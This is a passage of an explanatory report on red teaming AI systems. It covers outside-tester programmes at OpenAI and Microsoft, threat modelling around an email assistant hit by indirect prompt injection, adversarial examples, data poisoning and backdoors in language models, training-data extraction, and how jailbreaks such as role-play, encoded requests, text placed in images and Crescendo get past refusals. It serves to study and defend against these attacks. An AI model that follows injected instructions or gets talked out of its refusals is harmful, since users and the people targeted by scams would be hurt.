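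People who reused a dataset generally adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it, though they chose which parts to use. One participant concentrated on illegal activity because he considered it more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another noticed that BeaverTails, a collection of about 30,000 questions and answers, contained many rewordings of the same harmful act. A third removed 100 prompts about copyright from the HarmBench dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. If two companies test their models with the same dataset and both do well, both may have missed the harms it leaves out.

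People who wrote their own data had to decide for themselves what to include. One team building a dataset about social stigmas kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad was unsure whether to count questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law was different in his home country.

Choosing when to define the categories involves a trade-off. One participant settled on 22 types of risk before testing began, which made the coverage systematic but left little room for unexpected risks. Another collected real attempts to trick a chatbot and sorted them into six types afterwards. That method can pick up harms nobody had predicted, but it depends more on the judgement of whoever does the sorting.

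Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single questions and answers, even though a model that refuses a direct request may comply after a longer conversation that hides the purpose of the request. All 22 had a computing background, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects. One participant said that only a professional could judge whether a model's answer about making poison gas was accurate.

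### How OpenAI uses outside experts

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for major launches since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for the company, describe the process as a series of decisions, most of which OpenAI makes.

OpenAI's own staff set the initial priorities for testing because they have seen the early results and know what the new model will probably be able to do. For each area, they try to state what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

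The priorities determine whom OpenAI recruits. A tester may be an individual with specialist knowledge, an academic group or a company that sells red teaming. OpenAI also considers education, age, gender, location and languages, since similar people tend to try similar things. The testers can then widen or refine the list of topics the exercise covers.

OpenAI next decides which version they will see. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

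| What the testers get | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | An early look at the model's underlying abilities | Harder to use, and unlike the eventual product |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Tests of refusals and of abilities that later training added | Still doesn't match the safety of the product |
| Unreleased model with model and system safeguards | Tests of filters and other protections around the model | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service |
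| Released product | Tests of everything a customer would meet | The public is already using it |

Early access gives OpenAI the most time to act on a finding, but the finding may be out of date by launch. If a tester gets an unfinished model to explain how to forge a document, later safety training might remove the problem, or a filter might catch it. If the tester first sees the model after launch, the result is accurate, but customers could already have found the same problem. A thorough programme would therefore need more than one round of testing. None of the four levels is designed for studying a model's inner workings, and Ahmad and colleagues say this work may need deeper access.

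Testers also receive instructions, which can describe the model's known abilities and limits, the existing safeguards, the risks OpenAI cares about most and how to record results. When the aim is to discover unfamiliar problems, the instructions let testers explore as they like. In more structured exercises, they specify the topics, the imagined attackers and the format of the report.

The software testers use to reach the model also affects what they can find. An API lets them send many prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would experience. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side, which can reveal a failure that a single answer would not show.

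For each finding, the tester usually records the prompt and answer (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, how serious it seems, and the reasons for that rating. A common format makes it easier to turn the finding into a test that OpenAI can rerun on later models. Ahmad and colleagues expect such records to become harder to keep as conversations get longer and models use more tools, because the prompt and answer alone won't capture everything that happened.

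After that, OpenAI's staff compare the findings with company policy. If no policy covers an example, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. OpenAI makes the final decision and may disagree with a tester about whether an answer is acceptable. Testers' findings can still lead to changes. While testing DALL-E, they found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past the safeguards by using "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the forbidden content without naming it. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing the system. Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers accountable for what testers find.

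OpenAI publishes some results in its system cards, including examples that affected its decisions. One reason to limit what testers publish on their own is that a new jailbreak could help attackers before a fix is ready. Ahmad and colleagues call for strict access rules and responsible disclosure, which means that whoever finds a flaw gives the developer time to act before going public. They also note that choosing someone to test a model early may give that person an unfair lead in research or business.

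### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced its own programme for outsiders, the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), on 27 July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can have all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that testing now requires. The alliance has two parts, which give outsiders very different roles.

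Part of Microsoft's AI safety initiative funds independent research. Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents without requiring them to study a particular product or deliver a particular result. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Tseng's lab, which studies how technology affects relationships and everyday life. NYU (2026) gives the same figure for its Alignment Research Group, which works on the longer-term risks of very capable AI. If every lab received that amount, the total would be $450,000.

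The gifts come without conditions, so the labs should be free to publish what they find, including criticism of Microsoft. But they have some ties to the company. Tseng, for example, was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, where she contributed to its AI safety work. That experience gives her useful knowledge of how the company operates, though someone without it might ask different questions. Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in the announcement that partnerships with industry give researchers access to the most advanced technology. The announcement doesn't specify which models or products the labs can examine, or whether they will see them before release.

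The other part is closer to OpenAI's programme. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can take part directly in its red-team operations when a test needs a language, a region or a type of attack that its own staff don't know well. These specialists would presumably see more than the university labs. But the announcement leaves open what they may publish and what Microsoft must do with their findings, and their independence will depend on those terms. The alliance is also only a few months old, so it is too early to judge it by its results.

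### Contests and government institutes

At the other extreme, the 2023 DEF CON exercise opened the models to a large crowd. The organisers hid which model was which, so a participant who found a serious flaw couldn't warn the right customers. The organisation Humane Intelligence later published a report on the event, but with the names hidden, the public couldn't use the results to choose a safer product, and any pressure on a particular company had to come from inside that company.

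Companies also recruit outsiders through prize contests. Ahmad and colleagues cite an early example from 2021, when Twitter offered a bounty for finding bias in an algorithm. Companies such as Gray Swan now run contests for jailbreaks and attacks on agents. The organiser normally chooses the targets and the rules. One participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues organised contests in which people had to jailbreak a model within a set scenario and constraints. One contest produced more than two million chats, far too many for his team to hire people to read.

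That volume attracts companies, but it also means organisers need a quick and fair way to decide who has won. Contests therefore suit failures that are easy to recognise, such as a model revealing a password, and are less suited to bad advice that becomes harmful only over several weeks. Contestants influence the product only if the developer acts on what the organisers pass on. They may still benefit personally, as another participant in the same study did when he turned his entry in a 2024 contest into larger research projects.

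Government institutes can see more than the public and have no product to sell. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It planned to work with its British counterpart and to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The agreements let public officials examine models before customers could use them and publish some of their findings. But they were voluntary, and the companies still decided whether to release their models.

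## Planning an operation

Even a large red team can attack only a fraction of what its company releases. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Its AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, each a planned exercise against a named target. Most releases probably went out without an operation, although the two periods only partly overlap and one operation can cover several products.

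Microsoft's red team tests new technologies and those that could do the most damage, and product teams assess the rest themselves. The company's central testing also covers uses of AI that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

### Start from the harm

Once the team has a target, it has to decide which failures to look for. Microsoft's red team recommends working back from a harm that could happen in the real world, as with the pharmacy's chatbot. To find those harms, it advises considering what the system can do and where people will use it. Starting with an attack that worked last time mostly shows whether that attack still works.

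A system's capabilities limit which attacks are worth trying. A large language model may be able to read and act on a harmful request written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small model may be unable to decode it, so testing that model with encoded requests would probably waste time. Microsoft's red team calls such a model "capability constrained". The same reasoning applies to dangerous knowledge, since a model with only a rudimentary grasp of chemistry is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

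Useful abilities can also create openings for attackers. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to jailbreak. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a tester can check in a minute whether a model reads base64 by sending it a harmless encoded sentence. The tester should check again if the product team switches models.

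Where people use the system determines how much a failure matters. An invented detail does little damage in a short story but could injure someone in a summary of a patient's records.

For cybersecurity, Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI also suggest asking where a model's abilities change the risk by affecting an attack's speed, accuracy or cost, or the expertise it requires. A model that can write thousands of convincing phishing emails, each tailored to its recipient, therefore deserves more of the team's time than one that writes clumsy emails, which scammers can already write themselves.

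### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they could do it and what would happen as a result. Microsoft's red team uses the same parts in each one. Here they are for the email assistant from the start of this report, which summarises a user's messages and meets a scammer's hidden instruction:

| Part | Meaning | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or whole product under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email |
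| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer who can email the user but can't log in to the account |
| Tactic | A stage of the attack | Getting an instruction to the model |
| Technique | The method used at that stage | Indirect prompt injection, with the instruction hidden in an email |
| Procedure | The steps that reproduce the attack | Email a test account, ask for a summary and check it for the scammer's link |
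| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model can't reliably tell instructions from the text it is summarising |
| Impact | The resulting harm | The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware |

Security specialists abbreviate tactics, techniques and procedures as TTPs. Microsoft's team matches its tactics and techniques, where it can, to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues so that other security teams will recognise them.

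The table follows the order of the attack, but the planners start from the bottom. Suppose they most want to keep malware off customers' computers. For this attack to work, the user has to click the link, which means the link has to appear in the summary, and for that the model has to follow the hidden instruction. The red team can test each step, and the product team can try to block the attack at any of them. For instance, removing all links from summaries would prevent this impact without fixing the underlying weakness.

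The same weakness would be more serious if the assistant could also send email. The threat-modelling methods Microsoft has developed for agents cover the misuse of tools, agents gaining permissions they shouldn't have, false information planted in an agent's memory, and agents interfering with one another. More than 3,000 Microsoft engineers attended workshops on the subject.

### When the actor is an ordinary user

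In another scenario, an employee comes back from two weeks' holiday and asks the assistant what she missed. No scammer has planted anything in her mailbox. The assistant overlooks a message moving the due date of a supplier's invoice from Friday to Wednesday. It tells her the invoice is due on Friday, and she pays late.

The system is the same, but most of the plan has to change. The weakness is now the model's tendency to drop or invent details, and the impact is a late payment. Instead of hidden text, the testers need realistic mailboxes full of long threads in which people change their minds. They also need someone who has read those threads and knows what a correct summary would include. The fix will be different too, because a filter that catches injected instructions won't catch a wrong date.

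Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends that testers include ordinary users who had no part in developing the product. It suggests that people testing harmless scenarios may need less time than those imitating attackers. That may be true of a single session, but finding rare accidental errors can require many tests. If one summary in 200 contains a dangerous mistake, testers would have to check about 600 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding such a mistake.

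### Users in distress

Some users who mean no harm are much more vulnerable than the employee with the invoice. Microsoft's red team has posed as people in emotional distress in long conversations with chatbots to examine how the chatbots respond. In this threat model, the actor is the distressed user, the weakness is inadequate safety training and the impact is damage to the user's mental health.

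The hardest part of this plan is deciding what counts as a bad answer. A suggestion to call a helpline may help one person but make another feel dismissed. The team has therefore been helping to develop guidelines that cover the scenarios to test, the system behaviours to look for and their possible impact on users.

Related research shows how much such guidelines might have to cover. Researchers, one of them an intern at Microsoft Research, surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems and held workshops with others. They identified 19 AI behaviours, 21 harmful psychological effects and 15 personal contexts that could influence the outcome. A red team would have to choose from nearly 6,000 possible combinations, many of which won't make sense.

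Microsoft Research's *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI* describes a survey about how chatbots could support people during a suicidal crisis. The researchers planned to recruit about 400 adults in the United States who had experience of suicide or self-harm, either personally or through someone close to them. Clinical psychologists approved the questions.

Microsoft also has a new Sensitive Interactions Policy that requires product teams to limit human-like behaviour in chatbots and help users avoid emotional entanglement. This gives red teams a rule to test against, but there is no agreed way to measure the harm. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has a task force on psychological and social risks, whose members are still discussing how to define these risks and how to tell whether safeguards work.

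### Version, access and time

The planners must also choose which version to attack. Microsoft recommends testing both the underlying model and the application, before and after the product team adds safeguards. Comparing the two rounds shows whether the safeguards work. If the scammer's link appears in 30 of 100 summaries without a filter and in 28 with it, the filter has little effect.

Testing early leaves time for repairs, but the results may no longer hold at launch. OpenAI faces the same trade-off with its outside testers. Microsoft advises teams to use the product's own interface as much as possible, report which interface they used, and consider repeating tests on the real product if they began elsewhere.

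How much the testers know should depend on whom they are imitating. The scammer in the email example knows little more than the user's address. If the testers can read the developer's hidden instructions to the model, they will probably find a working attack sooner, but they won't learn how hard it would be for the scammer to find one.

Giving testers inside knowledge makes more sense when the attacker they are imitating could get it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for different requirements for different attackers, from persistent criminal groups and other non-state attackers to the best-resourced governments. A team imitating a government would get an employee's login details, access to buildings, full knowledge of how the system works, and network access equivalent to having a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The company has to provide these at the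 start because a government might spend a year acquiring them, and testers rarely have that long.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and automated methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Half an hour is enough to try the obvious attacks but too short to learn much about a chatbot whose advice gets worse over days of conversation. If testers find nothing in that time, their report should say how long they had.

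### Agreeing on what counts as failure

Suppose the email assistant shows the scammer's link but adds a warning that it looks suspicious. The red team may count this as a successful attack, while the product team says the warning worked. The two teams should agree on how to count such cases before testing starts, when neither has a result to defend.

Red teams can't define every failure in advance, because part of their purpose is to find new ones. Microsoft therefore starts with open-ended testing. The team then turns its findings into a list of harms, with definitions and examples, which it uses in later rounds and updates with any new harms. Microsoft has also published a "bug bar" that sets severity levels for common AI security flaws and content problems.

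A good definition specifies how to grade a mixed answer. Under the scoring rules in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a chatbot fails a trial if it does any one of several harmful things, such as telling a user in crisis that they are probably fine, making them feel ashamed, or presenting itself as better than human company. A chatbot that listens kindly and encourages the user to call a friend still fails if it also dismisses the danger. This strict rule prevents a warm tone from making up for a dangerous sentence, though graders can still misapply it.

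Defining the harm in the testers' instructions may make their attacks less successful. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model adapt them into 45 versions. The model then used each version to attack five models, making 22,500 attempts in all. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. They succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't.

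These differences are weak evidence about human testers. The definitions and examples came with the original instructions, so something else about those instructions may explain the results. Feffer and colleagues also suggest that a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal, which wouldn't be a problem with a human attacker. In any case, a company can let testers explore freely and give the full definition to the graders.

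The experiment gives better evidence on how the choice of harm affects the results, because the researchers deliberately varied the harm. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. A team's choice of harm can therefore affect its findings nearly as much as its choice of model.

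### Google's scenarios and rules

Fabian and Rosenblatt write that Google's red team first defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out the steps the attacker would take. To keep the scenario realistic, the team checks it against threat intelligence and research from other Google groups, and against where the company is adding AI to its products.

For the email assistant, Google's method and Microsoft's would probably lead to the same scammer. Google's is better at ruling out attacks that nobody would bother with, but it is unlikely to lead to the employee with the late invoice, because threat intelligence is about people who mean harm. Fabian and Rosenblatt also acknowledge that real attacks on AI have been rare, which leaves little history to learn from. Starting from harm seems the better way to list what to test, and threat intelligence can then help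 rank the tests that involve an attacker.

Before an operation begins, the red team and the organisation it is testing need rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues recommend that these set the scope, the threat model, the legal protections for testers, and who will disclose any flaws and when. Google's testers may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They can't bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They must never touch real customer data, even if they find a way to reach it, so they create synthetic accounts to attack. They also keep a detailed log, which helps defenders tell the exercise from a real attack and shows afterwards what the defenders missed.

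### How plans go wrong

Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for looking only at the model. A report that contains only prompts and replies is a sign of this problem. For the email assistant, such a report might show that the model obeys hidden instructions, even though nobody checked whether the user can click the link.

Teams also overlook easier routes to the same harm. They may spend weeks on a jailbreak that produces information anyone could find with a web search. Sinha and colleagues repeat this criticism of published jailbreak research. Other plans assume an unrealistic attacker. For example, an attack on the email assistant may work only for someone who already controls the user's mailbox and could simply read the messages.

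Some teams focus too much on improving a score. Sinha and colleagues criticise researchers who pursue small gains in attack success rate and pay less attention to the damage an attack would do. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask instead what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. A report that lists many successful attacks but doesn't describe their impact suggests that the team didn't consider this question.

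The last mistake, failing to list the harms that nobody tested, may not show until someone reads the results. Microsoft warns against treating a few striking examples as a measure of how common a harm is, and an absence of examples can be just as misleading. If nobody asked the email assistant to summarise a message from a doctor, the report will list no medical errors, and a manager may take that as good news.

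## Attacks on the model itself

Once a red team has chosen a harm and an actor, it needs a way to cause the failure. Many attacks go through the software around a model, but others target the trained network by changing what it learns or the input it receives. The six types of attack that Fabian and Crisp listed for Google in 2023 are still a useful classification, because they differ in what the attacker has to control.

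| Attack | What the attacker controls | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | Text the model reads | Invisible text tells an email filter that a phishing message is legitimate |
| Training-data extraction | Questions put to the model | A model trained on emails completes a sentence with someone's private news |
| Backdoor | The model or its file | A student retrains an essay grader to reward a secret word |
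| Adversarial example | An input, such as a photo | Faint noise gets an unknown person recognised as a celebrity |
| Data poisoning | Some of the training data | A student adds the secret word to the best essays in the training data |
| Exfiltration | Queries to the model, or a way into the company's network | A rival collects a model's answers and trains a copy on them |

Jailbreaks have no row of their own, since Google classed the search for them as adversarial testing.

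### Adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers and calculates a score for each possible label. During training, software measures the classifier's error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to increase the loss, while keeping the change small:

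maximise J(θ, x + η, y), with no element of η larger than ε

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *θ* the weights and *J* the loss. The attacker adds *η* to the picture, and *ε* is the most that any single number may change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick approximate solution called the fast gradient sign method:

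η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows whether slightly raising each number in the picture would increase or reduce the loss. The method then moves every number by the full *ε* in the direction that increases the loss. Software can compute the gradient efficiently with the same technique developers use in training.

Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the 100,000 numbers in a picture by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "dog" if the total is positive. The weights have an average size of 0.01, and a photo of a dog scores +4. The attacker changes every number by 0.007, which was about the smallest step an ordinary digital image could record in one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00007 on average, but together they lower it by 7. The photo now scores −3, so the classifier no longer labels it a dog.

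Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by about 0.02, because most of the changes would cancel out. A product team that tests its classifier on grainy photos therefore learns little about how the classifier will handle an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. A more complex network, trained to recognise all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers then trained a network of that kind on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, and its error rate on such attacks fell to 17.9%. Its average confidence when wrong was still 81%, so sending only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would have missed many of the mistakes.

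They attributed the weakness to networks behaving too much like the simple classifier above, in which the effects of small changes add up linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea and found that the networks it examined were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The adding up of small effects fully explains the attack on a simple classifier, but seems to explain only part of it for deep networks. The attack works whatever the cause, but the disagreement is a reason to doubt any claimed fix for the underlying cause.

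Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which an outsider usually doesn't have. But an example that fools one model often fools another. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, images made to fool the specially trained network also fooled the original one 40.9% of the time. Fabian and Crisp describe an attacker who wants to get forbidden photos past a social network's filter. He alters the photos to fool a substitute model on his own computer, then uploads them until one gets through. A copy of the filter stolen by a rival would be an even better substitute.

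When a red team runs this attack, it learns how small a change can succeed and whether a publicly available model is similar enough to the target model to help an attacker.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the examples a model learns from. In the crudest version, the attacker mislabels examples so that the model gets worse at everything, which the developer will probably notice. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with a backdoor, which leaves normal performance intact and causes bad behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a faint pattern in an image, a particular word or a style of writing.

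Google's essay-grading example shows two ways to plant a backdoor in a model. A developer has trained a language model to grade students' essays and protected it against prompt injection, but has forgotten to restrict access to the model itself. A student finds it and trains it a little more, so that it gives the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". In the second version, the student can't alter the model but can edit the essays used to train it. He adds "Serendipity" to all the essays with the best grade, and the model learns to associate the word with good work. Both graders would still mark ordinary essays sensibly, so a teacher who tested them only on those wouldn't notice the backdoor.

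Fabian and Crisp also warn that many formats for storing models can contain executable code, so an attacker can publish a tampered model that installs malware on the computer of anyone who loads it.

Few attackers can reach a company's private training data, but much of the data that large models learn from is on the public web. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and developers download the pictures later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put different pictures at the old addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset of captioned images, at about $60.

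Fabian and Crisp's report cited research suggesting that planting text in 0.01% of a dataset was enough to poison a model, which would be 26 million tokens for a language model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs far less. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models learned from proportionally more text. Into each training set the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began normally and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase.

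The attack worked on models of every size tested when the training data contained 250 of the attacker's documents, but failed with 100. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. A bigger training set therefore gives less protection than one might expect, because the attacker doesn't have to add more documents.

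Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They also planted a more dangerous backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B during the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

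It is less clear how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues planted one that switched a model's output from English to German, and it slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. But *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites earlier research in which backdoors survived safety training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor grew stronger after the initial training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for a model with 4 billion weights, then tested the model after each training stage with 32 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 0.2% of tasks after the initial training, 22.5% after the model had learned from example answers, and 20% at the end of training.

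Those figures come from a single training run, and the experiments planted different behaviours, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A backdoor meant for an agent may have no visible effect until the model has learned to act as one. A red team that finds no backdoor in an early version therefore can't assume the finished model has none.

Testers cannot expect to find an unknown trigger by trying phrases. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 8 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. It is more useful to test whether an attacker could plant a trigger, for example by trying to slip a harmless marked document into the training data or to replace a stored model without anyone noticing. Much of the protection is ordinary security. Google vice president Royal Hansen said in an interview with Venables (2023) in *The Prompt* that locking down systems and models can significantly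 reduce the risk of poisoning and backdoors.

### Getting training data back out

An attacker may be able to extract private information from a model's training data just by sending the model prompts. A language model learns to predict the next token, and it can only predict a rare piece of text, such as a phone number, accurately by memorising it.

Fabian and Crisp imagine a model trained on people's emails to help users finish their sentences. An attacker types the beginning of a sentence about why a colleague, John Doe, has been missing work. If the training data included emails in which John told friends about his job search, the model may fill in that he was at an interview.

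In one experiment, researchers had a model trained on internet text generate a large amount of text, then used a method called membership inference to estimate which passages came from the training data. They recovered several people's names, postal and email addresses, and phone and fax numbers, although this information appeared only once in the data.

Extracting memorised training data requires little beyond querying the model and sorting its output. An outsider can't easily tell a memorised phone number from an invented one, but a company's own red team can search the training data to check. If the number is there, the team has found both a leak and a failure in the process that should have removed it. A filter may hide that particular number, but the model will still have memorised it.

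### Why jailbreaks work

A jailbreak leaves the model's weights and training data unchanged, and the person using it usually controls only one side of a conversation. Jailbreaks work because safety training conflicts with other things the model has learned and covers fewer situations than the rest of its training.

Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions, stay consistent with the conversation and refuse harmful requests. A single answer can usually do all three, but role-play can bring these goals into conflict. If a user sets up a story and asks for a character's next line, following instructions and staying consistent both mean staying in character, even when the character would say something the chatbot should refuse to say. A convincing story can lead the chatbot to stay in character instead of refusing.

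Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built an automated voice scammer using a language model. Their prompt described persuasion techniques and assured the model that nobody would be harmed, and that assurance was enough to make it accept the goal of scamming someone. The software that gave the model a realistic voice with an adjustable tone was readily available, so the model's refusal was the main obstacle for a scammer. A tester who read the model's replies one at a time might have marked many of them harmless, since a friendly question about someone's bank is alarming only as part of a scam.

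Encoded requests exploit gaps in safety training. A large model is trained on so much text that it may learn to read base64, ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and dozens of languages. Developers can't write examples of refusals in every form the model can read. If nearly all of the examples are in plain English, the model may decode a harmful request but fail to refuse it.

When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, even though the later training had used only English. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether the same is true of languages with much less text online. A red team that speaks only the major languages could easily overestimate a model's safety.

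Microsoft's team also tested a model that takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the team placed the malicious instructions on top of an image. Evidently, the model could read the words, but its safety training had not prepared it well enough to refuse them in an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the model or give success rates, so it is unclear how common the weakness is. Red teams can check for similar weaknesses by sending the same request through every kind of input a product accepts and comparing the answers.

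Gradual pressure over several messages exploits both the model's competing aims and the gaps in its safety training. Crescendo, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call highly effective against a wide range of models, starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. The model's earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing, so each time it complies, it becomes more likely to comply again. Safety training may also contain few examples of long conversations that gradually become harmful.

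These jailbreaks require an account and some patience, but no special equipment. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged in 2025 that jailbreaking most models still took few resources. A test result that describes the weakness, such as "refuses in text but not in images", is more useful than a list of prompts that worked last week, because the product team could block all of those prompts without fixing the problem.

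Prompt injection exploits similar weaknesses, but its harm usually depends on the surrounding application.

### Do simple attacks work as well as sophisticated ones?

In a gradient-based attack on a language model, software uses the gradient to find an adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with agreement. Microsoft's team looked for such suffixes on forums and found none. Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that simple attacks are often as effective as gradient-based ones, and sometimes more effective, so they advise red teams to try the simple ones first.

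They give three reasons:

- Gradient-based attacks need a lot of computing.
- They usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide.
- The model is normally only one part of a system, so an attacker may do better by combining several weaknesses.

Access is less of a problem for a company testing its own model, because its red team can often get the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report no direct comparison of success rates. They base the claim on their extensive experience and on a study of phishing pages.

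*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined whether criminals were using adversarial examples against a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages. Among those imitating the 40 most targeted domains, the researchers found 9,174 about which the detector was uncertain. They inspected 4,600 of these, stopping when they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Two of the researchers then worked out what the attacker had probably done to each.

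The tricks were simple, and none of them required computing a gradient. Attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped part of the image on 20. On some pages they left out the logo or the name. Phishers have used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

The detector gave uncertain results for these pages and passed them to human analysts, so Bullwinkel and colleagues overstate the result when they say the pages successfully evaded the classifier. A perfect attack would have made the detector classify the page as legitimate with high confidence, and the page would never have entered the study. Apruzzese and colleagues also chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed changes too faint to see. They acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made any of the pages without asking them.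 *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a follow-up study, adds that without access to the detector it is hard to verify that the visible trick caused the uncertain result.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reviewed 6,000 phishing pages that had escaped detection, 1,000 for each model tested, and found that attackers frequently changed logos, login forms and pop-ups. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient-based attacks as impractical, because outsiders can't see the gradients or freely query the detector. Network traffic must also follow strict rules, which limits how attackers can alter it.

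Facebook's defences against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, show how much the rest of the system can help protect a classifier. The company first looks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour. A classifier examines the content last. An attacker who sends thousands of slightly altered pictures to learn what the classifier accepts will probably set off the first check. Facebook doesn't reveal which check led it to block an attacker.

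But a simple attack can still take a lot of work. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which participants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Participants could see the detectors' scores but not their inner workings. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two security scientists, needed only 320 queries, but they relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and submitted their last attempt on the final day of the 42-day contest. They spent some of that time waiting to see how others did. One person finished in 12 days with 608 queries, and another team made 9,982, probably automating most of the work. A red team that reports only the number of queries can make an attack that took weeks of expert work look easy.

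Attackers can also search by trial and error, without clever guesses or gradients. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) presents software that hides phishing pages from detectors this way. It queries the detector and chooses among changes to the page's code, including 14 new ones that leave the page's appearance and function intact. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. A gradient makes that search more efficient by identifying the parts of the file that matter most.

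The evidence supports Microsoft's advice to begin with simple attacks. Most real attackers seem to use them, and a product that can't withstand them isn't ready for harder ones. But the evidence doesn't show that simple attacks find a model's worst failures, and in several situations a red team should use optimised attacks as well.

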